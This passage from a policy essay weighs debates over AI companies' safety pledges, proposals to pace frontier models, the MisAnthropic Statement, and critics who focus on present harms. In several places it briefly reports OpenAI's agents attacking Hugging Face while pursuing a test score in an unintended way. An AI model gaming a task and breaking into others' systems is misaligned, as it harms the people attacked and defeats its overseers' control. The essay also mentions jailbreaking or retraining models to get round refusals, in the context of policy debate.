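Evidence about influence from inside the companies also comes from people who have given up on it. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they had to get there first because they believed no rival would be as careful. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* adds that he feared competition would eventually push even a conscientious company to take greater risks, though he didn't accuse Anthropic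 of cutting corners on safety now.

If Coxon is right, hiring more conscientious people won't fix the problem, because Anthropic already has them. The Institute's own ratings offer some support for this. eWeek reports that its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the highest grade of any company, and OpenAI a C. Both got a D+ on existential safety, the category that matters most to the argument about superintelligence. Anthropic's employees may well have made it better than its rivals in many respects, but by this measure they haven't made it any readier for superintelligence.

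### Pacing instead of pausing

The best recent evidence for working with the companies is that their heads have begun to call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He describes Anthropic as a middle way between building nothing, which would deny people the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian governments, and building too fast, which would be reckless. He writes that a careful and successful company could make others compete on safety, in "a race to the top", but he now thinks this isn't enough.

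In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) calls Amodei's essay a real reversal. (Ball is a blogger who grades AI companies on their documentation, not to be confused with Dean Ball.) She says he changed his mind because AI systems across the industry, including Anthropic's, were getting better at building their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei still thinks the Institute's 2023 pause letter came too early, because models at that time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying alignment in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

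This argument has some merit. If the most useful safety research needs capable models, researchers would have learned less from six months with GPT-4 than from six months with the models of 2026. But the Institute also wanted the time to be used for setting up regulators, audits and liability rules, which governments could have begun in 2023 without better models.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Dave Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition pushes companies towards the worst outcomes, but asks why one of the competitors should set the speed. Anthropic was winning the race when the essay appeared, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve its lead even if Amodei is entirely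 sincere, which is a good reason to want somebody else to write the rules.

Amodei has offered more detail since. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that it is a mistake to think of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they hold a model back when something seems wrong. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he also disclosed a delay in training at the company. His proposals for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through in turn, have five parts:

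- Companies would have to assess the risks of their systems.
- They would have to submit to testing and audits.
- Outside evaluators would work within the companies, with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The industry would pace the development of the leading models.

The outside evaluators are meant to address a weakness Amodei had already admitted. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but, as he wrote in the September essay (quoted by Brittney Ball), "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

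He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that a pause might let authoritarian states get ahead, that AI's benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This assurance resembles the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, but it is weaker because he names no test result that would lead the company to that conclusion.

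Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Dario Amodei's essay is a step forward but doesn't go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reads Amodei as implying that the United States could make the risk very small by slowing down on its own. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

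OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, suggested that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer could pass one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

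As a yardstick OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that really occur in a text of *n* tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a floor on perplexity. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the score with little compute, and people don't have to agree on what intelligence is to use it.

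Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It can become much better at hacking or planning without predicting ordinary text any better, so a company that had reached the floor would have a strong incentive to focus on reinforcement learning. A company could also game the measure simply by making its model report less confidence. A model that halved the probability it reported for every correct token would double its perplexity, for example from 4 to 8, without becoming any less capable.

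These are good objections to the yardstick, and any other single number would probably have similar faults, as Aguirre's cap on computation does. The proposal is more interesting for its structure, which is closer to the Institute's demand than to a voluntary promise by one company:

| Promise or demand | Who would have to stop | What would let them go on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Anthropic, whatever its rivals did | Protections that matched its models' abilities |
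| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Anthropic, if it was ahead and saw a significant risk of catastrophe | Its own judgement that the risk was acceptable |
| OpenAI's 2026 proposal | Every laboratory that joined | Adequate safeguards at each limit |
| Superintelligence Statement | Everyone | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |

The public has no say in OpenAI's version, and nobody has yet settled who would decide if the safeguards are adequate. But the company's founders now accept in principle that building superintelligence should wait for evidence of safety. A year earlier, Altman had not signed a statement saying this.

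The people inside the companies surely deserve some credit for the proposals, but it is hard to know how much. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Amodei and Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to develop ways to slow AI down, and a chief executive who signs alongside his employees is presumably listening to them. But the proposals also followed an alarming accident, public resignations and, in OpenAI's case, an American election in which candidates had campaigned on regulating AI. Outside opposition may have made it easier for the companies to agree with their own staff. The two approaches might even depend on each other, because a company has more to gain from a moderate rule when a prohibition is the likely alternative.

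### The MisAnthropic Statement

Tegmark and Aguirre were not satisfied with Amodei's September essay. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, both signed a three-sentence statement against the company. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the Center for AI Safety organised the statement.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI might escape human control or give a few people too much power, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to oppose its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

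On its page about the statement, the Institute quotes the signatories as arguing that people must "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its bid for technological dominance. Neither phrase appears in the published text. They may come from an earlier draft, but a reader who saw only the Institute's summary would think the signatories had asked for something more definite than they did.

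The charge about racing is well supported, partly by Anthropic's own statements. The Future of Life Institute points to the company's share filing, which says that Claude writes over 90 per cent of its own code and that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Tegmark accuses the company of having "two faces" because it warns the public of extinction while telling investors about a competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise argues that the company's conduct does not match its branding.

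The word "quietly" is less fair, at least for February's change, which Anthropic announced and Kaplan explained to a magazine. It fits some earlier revisions better. Carlsmith mentions complaints that the company had loosened its security requirements so that they no longer covered employees with access to its models, though he hadn't looked into this closely and thought the change might have been reasonable.

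The complaint about lobbying rests largely on two bills. The Institute says that in 2024 Anthropic would not back a California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. The governor vetoed that bill, and the following year Anthropic endorsed a milder one, which became law. In October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

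Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft, saying it translated the company's published ideas and had been shared with a few congressional offices. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) wasn't persuaded. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it would settle for, and that this bill asked for too little. The draft is the most serious evidence against working from the inside, because the chance to support good regulation is one of Carlsmith's main reasons for doing so. The bill left out pacing even though the people who wanted it were already at Anthropic in September.

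In both essays, Amodei defends the company by arguing that a careful developer at the front can influence how everyone else builds AI, and that leaving would hand that position to someone worse. He wrote in September that Anthropic had long faced accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for warning about AI and asking for rules.

A defender could also argue that the statement punishes candour. A rival that never mentions extinction can't be a hypocrite about it, so other companies might conclude that it is safer to say nothing. It is also odd that Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty" company a few months after his own Institute had given it the best grade. The preamble partly addresses this by stating that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and profits from the reputation. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic, had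 similarly feared that having so many safety researchers there would discourage criticism of the company, and that people would take his joining as an endorsement.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". They include Tegmark, Aguirre and Nate Soares, but also Guillaume Verdon, who wants civilisation to build greater intelligence as fast as it can. Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus signed, though both have told the public not to worry about extinction by AI. Other signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's agents had attacked; critics of AI's present harms, such as Rumman Chowdhury; and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

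The signatories could all sign because the statement says that Anthropic warns of uncontrollable AI but leaves open whether the warning is true. Pinker can think the danger imaginary and still object to a company that proclaims it and carries on anyway. Verdon can object to the lobbying. None of the statement's three sentences asks for a pause, a licence or a prohibition, so the signatures are evidence of distrust of one company, but not of support for the Institute's demand. The Institute's page also obscures this. It opens by stating that experts agree the pursuit of recursive self-improvement will rapidly create systems nobody can control, and it presents the signatories as responding to that danger, which Pinker, for one, doesn't believe in.

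About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had signed by the 24th (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The share sale still raised a record sum of more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

A year earlier, one of Carlsmith's readers had asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to take Anthropic out of the race. Investors now have little power to do so. Fortune reported in October that a trust elects most of the board, that its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, and that a single share controlled by the seven founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. So if employees can persuade the founders to leave the race, the founders can do it without asking shareholders.

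## The objection that talk of extinction hides present harms

Rumman Chowdhury, who signed the statement against Anthropic, works in AI ethics, a field that studies how AI harms people now. Many researchers in this field take no side on whether to join the AI companies or campaign against superintelligence, because they think superintelligence is the wrong subject. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna listed what they would rather discuss, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. They and their colleagues reject the Institute's premise that publicly demanding a prohibition does no greater harm elsewhere.

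Critics who raise this objection make three claims, which people often treat as one. The first is that attention is limited, so talk of extinction draws it away from discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The second is that warnings about godlike machines advertise AI companies' products. The third is that the warnings come from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate moral choice. These claims are separate, since warnings could be good advertising without drawing attention away from other harms, and someone can fear extinction without being a longtermist.

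### The researchers whom the pause letter cited

The first work cited in the 2023 pause letter was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models and on people's tendency to see a mind behind fluent text. On 31 March 2023 four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* gives their position in brief: the harms are real and present, and they come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. (DAIR is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after Google dismissed her.)

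Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as supporting several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the dangers they considered urgent were the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few firms, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They also rejected the letter's suggestion that society should prepare to adapt to whatever AI brings, because that would mean adjusting to the priorities of "a few privileged individuals".

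*Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (2023) reproduces the rules that the letter's critics wanted instead of a pause. Companies would have to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model designs, and be accountable for their products' outputs. Lawmakers could pass such rules without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

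The pause letter also asked for audits and liability, so the two sides were closer on regulation than their tone suggests. They differed mainly over which systems mattered. A pause would have stopped the next model and left GPT-4 on the market, whereas the four authors wanted rules for products people were already using. They also wrote that the race was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". Aguirre argued much the same two years later, when he asked governments to block superintelligence altogether.

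Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also quotes Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter had cited. She had argued that AI didn't need human-level intelligence to worsen climate change and the risk of nuclear war, because it could already do so by influencing people's decisions. Her complaint fits less easily under "present harms", because she was describing threats to civilisation from existing AI.

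Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He added that by citing researchers the Institute claimed only that they endorsed the sentence that cited them, not the whole letter. This defence fails because that sentence was about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", the phrase that the four authors called hype.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the letter that same week in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but thought the letter had chosen a speculative version of each. In response to the letter's warning about floods of propaganda, they argued that producing false text is easy and getting people to read it is hard. They worried more about people trusting tools that make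 plausible mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, used software to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41. Against the letter's question of whether machines should take every job, they pointed to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic material for ChatGPT. On safety, they were concerned less with losing control of civilisation than with hackers, who could soon turn insecure AI assistants against their owners.

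They wrote that a pause "does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models". They wanted product safety and consumer protection law tailored to each use of AI, and suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts. They also feared that exaggerated warnings would lead companies to restrict access to their models, making it harder for outsiders to find faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about pauses applies equally to the Superintelligence Statement, which would leave every existing system in place. They were right to expect security problems from software that can act, but those problems have also involved the behavior the Institute had been warning about. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they caused a present harm of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor had described, and they did it by pursuing a test score in a way that nobody intended.

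### Whether the warnings are advertisements

Bender said at the time that most of the letter's questions were "unhinged AI hype, helping those building this stuff sell it", according to Tech Policy Press' *AI researchers executives call for pause on training new systems*. The suspicion of hype grew two months later, when Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. Dylan Baker of DAIR called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Gebru still held this view in a Guardian column of May 2026, excerpted in Tafani (2026), *when you talk about these systems as conscious*. She pointed out that OpenAI first presented itself as a non-profit that would "save us" from dangerous machines and that Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

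In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives draw attention to a future catastrophe as a corporate strategy. It makes the harm they do now look small and makes them seem the only people able to prevent the worst. He considers this a better strategy than that of the cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Even the nuclear industry, he notes, always played down its dangers. He suspects that the pause letter served the same strategy, since Elon Musk and the other executives who signed it didn't pause anything.

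The theory that warnings of extinction are advertising fits some warnings much better than others. An executive who signs a sentence about extinction sounds important and promises nothing, whereas a prohibition would forbid the company's product. None of the American chief executives whom Tegmark approached signed the Superintelligence Statement, and at least one would have if demands like the Institute's were good advertising. Tegmark also told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the pause letter.

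*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that fear of AI had attracted investment. (Risto Uuk works for the Institute.) Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed other people at the same time. Anthropic's share sale suggests that warnings of catastrophe don't put investors off, though it can't show that the warnings attracted them.

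Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, makes a historical version of the charge that is harder to dismiss. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres says longtermists promoted AGI as a saviour, billionaires believed them, and the longtermists panicked only after companies began to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic were indeed both started by people who feared what would happen if someone less careful built AGI first. Torres's criticism of what some people worried about AI did is serious, but it is a poor reason to oppose a prohibition that would stop the companies those people helped to create.

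### Whether the demand depends on longtermism

Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and the Institute a longtermist organisation sympathetic to a future of enhanced posthumans and trillions of digital people. AlgorithmWatch published the fullest recent version of this criticism, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, in September 2025. They accept that AI has long-term risks and that future people matter, but object to a calculation in which even a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would prevent an almost unlimited number of future lives outweighs anything that affects only people now alive, including their human rights. They argue that concern for present harms can never take priority under this method, so people focused on those harms can't really cooperate with longtermists who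 keep using it.

Müller and Spielkamp add that the 1 per cent figure comes from asking experts to guess about something that has never happened, so it is not a measured frequency like the odds of a coin toss. They also suspect that longtermists favour disaster scenarios with short, simple chains of causes. Violations of human rights could erode democracy, and a world of weakened democracies might be unable to cooperate against any great danger, including AI. Müller and Spielkamp consider that path to collapse comparably plausible and say longtermists give it far less attention.

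The Institute's conclusion doesn't depend on the longtermist arithmetic these critics attack, which counts the lives of future generations. If superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive, the expected toll would be 82 million, more than die each year from all causes. At Dean Ball's figure of 0.01 per cent, it would be 820,000. If the chance were tiny, say one in a million, the toll would fall to about 8,200, and extinction would be the overriding concern only if future generations were counted too. Someone who puts the risk at several per cent can make the case without them.

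Müller and Spielkamp can answer that this calculation also relies on an invented probability. That's fair, but it doesn't make the probability zero, and the Institute's case can also be made without multiplying anything. A company that risks everyone's life without asking violates their rights whatever the odds. The demand for "strong public buy-in" fits this argument, which is closer to AlgorithmWatch's own emphasis on rights and democracy than to longtermist calculation.

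Another of their complaints barely applies to the Institute. They say that people who talk about superintelligence treat it as inevitable, so that citizens can only ask how to align it and never whether they want it. This describes several companies well. But a month after the critics published, the Institute called for a prohibition, which assumes that people can decide not to build superintelligence.

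### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

The claim about attention is the one that can be tested empirically, and the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested it most directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

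Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of each within ten years, and how significant each would be. If worry about extinction displaces other worries, people who had read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05.

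| What people rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
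| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more worried about everything else. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which would have supported the critics, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe. Hoes also had no obvious wish to clear the extinction camp. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary from that camp, complains that she announced the result by calling their concern "sci-fi doom".

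Reading five headlines once is a weak imitation of following three years of news coverage. More importantly, participants could give high ratings to every danger in the table, while a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see minds in machines, rightly says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

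An analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023 examined whether interest in other AI concerns had fallen after interest in extinction jumped that spring, following the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Its author works in AI governance and acknowledges being closer to the people who worry about extinction. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics had risen, and searches for well-known critics and their organisations had mostly risen too. In a statistical model, interest in extinction was associated with less interest in copyright and more in Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, but most subjects showed no clear effect, and the author considered the model weak evidence.

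Ford Foundation grants to groups working on present harms also grew. The foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, or about $114,000 a year and then $443,000. Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. These figures don't show whether talk of extinction diverted money from such work, because foundations take months to decide on a grant and interest in AI of every kind was booming. If total spending on a subject triples while one part of it grows by half, that part has more money than before but half its former share. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, far more than Ford's grants, but nobody has shown that the donors would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination.

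Policymakers' actions are better evidence than searches, and they are mixed. President Biden's order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI summit the following month, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects linked to extinction. In California in 2024, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed the one about catastrophes. If the two causes were competing there, the one concerned with extinction lost. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some competition is possible. For example, someone worried about today's models might spend money on removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

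Kayser-Bril cites a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence about extinction and, a few seconds later, praised the voluntary rules of American AI companies. He says she then pushed for a weaker AI Act. She did change the subject, and the Commission's earlier papers on AI had not mentioned the collapse of society. But companies and governments also had commercial reasons to want a weaker law, and the Act still passed in 2024 with rules on the use of AI in hiring, credit and policing. The Institute had supported the Act.

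The critics' best recent example is Bernie Sanders, who built his career on workers' rights but in late April 2026 held a panel on the existential threat of AI, with Tegmark as a speaker. Bender and Hanna (2026) despaired of the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. Their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a digital rights researcher, objected that nobody talks about nuclear weapons as if the bombs made the decisions, while talk of runaway AI hides the people who build it and profit from it. Yet Maréchal also said she had been impressed by a press conference Sanders held with union leaders a few weeks earlier, so he had made time for both subjects. Bender also recalled that the Senate had devoted an AI forum entirely to existential risk in 2023, but it was only one of nine.

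There is no good evidence that talk of extinction has reduced action on present harms, and the only experiment points the other way. Nobody has yet measured its effect on how legislators and regulators spend their time, which is where it would matter most. Critics also charge that such talk hides who is responsible. That charge is easier to answer in the Institute's case, because the Institute wants companies to be liable for harm and their executives to face prosecution.

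### Whether the Declaration answers the critics

The Institute tried early on to show that it cared about both kinds of harm. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* includes one from October 2023, written with the campaign group Encode Justice, that asked for three American policies against "both present harms and emerging threats". The Pro-Human Declaration of March 2026 goes much further, and most of its principles have nothing to do with superintelligence. One can compare it with what the "Stochastic Parrots" authors wanted in 2023:

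| Their concern in 2023 | The Declaration's answer in 2026 |
|---|---|
| People can't tell when media are synthetic | Companies must label content that people could mistake for human work |
| Builders don't answer for their products' output | Developers and deployers are liable, and executives face criminal penalties in some cases |
| Companies don't disclose training data and model designs | AI must be "transparent", and people may see, correct and delete their own data |
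| A few firms gather too much power | No AI monopolies, bailouts or undue influence over regulation |
| AI companies exploit workers | A general promise of shared prosperity, with nothing on the people who label data |
| AI reproduces discrimination | Nothing specific |

The Declaration also demands that companies test chatbots before release for their effect on suicidal thoughts, and forbids them to exploit children's emotional attachment. Its preamble attacks an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, which is close to what the four authors had accused the Institute of wanting. But the Declaration omits copyright, the environment and discrimination, the harm that AI ethics researchers have studied longest. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, evidently noticed some of these gaps. It supported only the "spirit" of the principles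 and attached its own statement, which adds copyright, civil rights, collective bargaining and a warning against "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes".

The answer persuaded at least one prominent critic to endorse the Declaration. Hardin lists Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation among the endorsers, though she said in 2023 that a "ghost story" about AI was diverting attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. Endorsers agree only with the Declaration's spirit, so she has not necessarily changed her mind about superintelligence. The answer did not persuade Bender and Hanna. When Maréchal remarked that the people who fear extinction claim to speak for billions not yet born, Hanna said, "It's pro-human, don't you know?", and Maréchal answered, "Pro post-human."

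Voters seem to have less trouble combining concern about present harms with concern about extinction. In the poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 73 per cent of 1,004 likely voters wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proved it safe, so at least 42 per cent must have wanted both. If anything, present harms have begun to replace extinction in the Institute's own campaigning. For example, it celebrated the midterm elections without mentioning superintelligence.

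## Objections to the Institute's campaigning, money and allies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Institute about half a billion dollars, largely by accident. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him half of all their tokens as a publicity stunt. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* recounts that the tokens' paper value soon passed $1 billion and Buterin, who expected the bubble to burst, hurried to get rid of them. He exchanged some and gave the money to various causes, then split the rest between a fund for medical relief in India and the Institute. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he thought the Institute would be able to sell only $10 million to $25 million worth, but it sold about $500 million worth.

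On 13 March 2026 Buterin published a long post on X saying he disagreed with what the Institute had become. He and several other critics doubt the last of its premises, that publicly demanding a prohibition helps and does no greater harm elsewhere. Their objections are to its political methods, so people who want the prohibition could make many of the same objections.

### Buterin's reasons

Buterin says the Institute won him over in 2021 with a plan that covered nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. It has since turned to cultural and political campaigning. By his account, the Institute justifies this shift by saying that AGI has changed the situation and that somebody has to counter the AI companies' lobbying money. This is a fair answer to the charge that it abandoned its plan, because a group that thinks superintelligence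 may be close has good reason to drop some of its other work.

Buterin's main worry is that political campaigns with a lot of money turn people against the cause and produce remedies that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even if the campaigners didn't intend this. His example is biosafety, where he says the Institute's main approach has been to build safeguards into AI models and biological synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. People can get round a model's safeguards by tricking it, or by retraining a downloaded copy until it stops refusing. Campaigners who have relied entirely on refusals may then want to ban models that anyone can download, and after that may want one "good-guy AI company" to dominate the world and keep everyone else from catching up. Buterin thinks this would turn the rest of the world against the campaigners.

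He doesn't seem to object to the aim. The same post praises the Pro-Human Declaration, which includes the prohibition, as a "very good philosophical path forward" because it would keep humans in charge. He objects to the remedy in his point about safeguards and to the strategy in his point about big money. The Institute could answer the point about money by spending less, but that wouldn't make the safeguards harder to get round.

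The last step of his argument doesn't fit the Institute well. The Superintelligence Statement makes no exception for a favoured company, and Tegmark and Aguirre have since signed a statement against the company most likely to get one. The fear of authoritarian control applies better to Aguirre's plan for chips that a regulator can switch off.

In a January 2025 essay, Buterin himself suggested a version of that plan, in which the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so nobody could shut down a rival and keep their own machines running. He would want this only if legal liability proved too weak. Aguirre's licences would let a regulator stop one model at a time, which is more precise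 but also easier to abuse.

Buterin would rather pay for defensive technology, which helps people withstand attacks from any source. CryptoPotato reports that his recent funding includes about $40 million for secure hardware and related systems. Such defences need no treaty and don't give any official control of an off switch. They would have been useful against the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But a defence against superintelligence has to hold against something better than its designers at finding flaws, and nobody knows how to test for that. Since people can build defences and prohibit superintelligence at the same time, this alternative counts against the Institute's case only if defences would be enough by themselves. Buterin's emergency brake suggests he isn't sure they would be.

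### Whether the campaign has set its own cause back

Some critics charge that the Institute's campaigning provokes a backlash. The clearest example is the 2023 pause letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz regrets having welcomed because it gave opponents something to mock.

The Institute made the letter easier to mock by opening it for signatures without checking who was signing. The early list included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, neither of whom had signed. The Institute then began to verify names, but by then journalists had a more interesting story than the letter. Failing to check signatures was a bad and avoidable mistake, because the letter's force came mainly from its list of signatories.

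The six-month term caused more lasting trouble. Six months passed without a pause or a disaster, which made it easy to treat the letter as a failed prediction, although it had not predicted a disaster in that time. The Superintelligence Statement sets no date, so it can't expire in the same way.

It is hard to tell how much harm the letter did. Two months after it appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement about extinction, and that autumn the British government held a summit on AI safety. By 2025 the White House was openly hostile to talk of slowing down. The statement and the summit might have alarmed Mowshowitz's opponents enough to organise even without the letter, and they would probably have found something else to mock.

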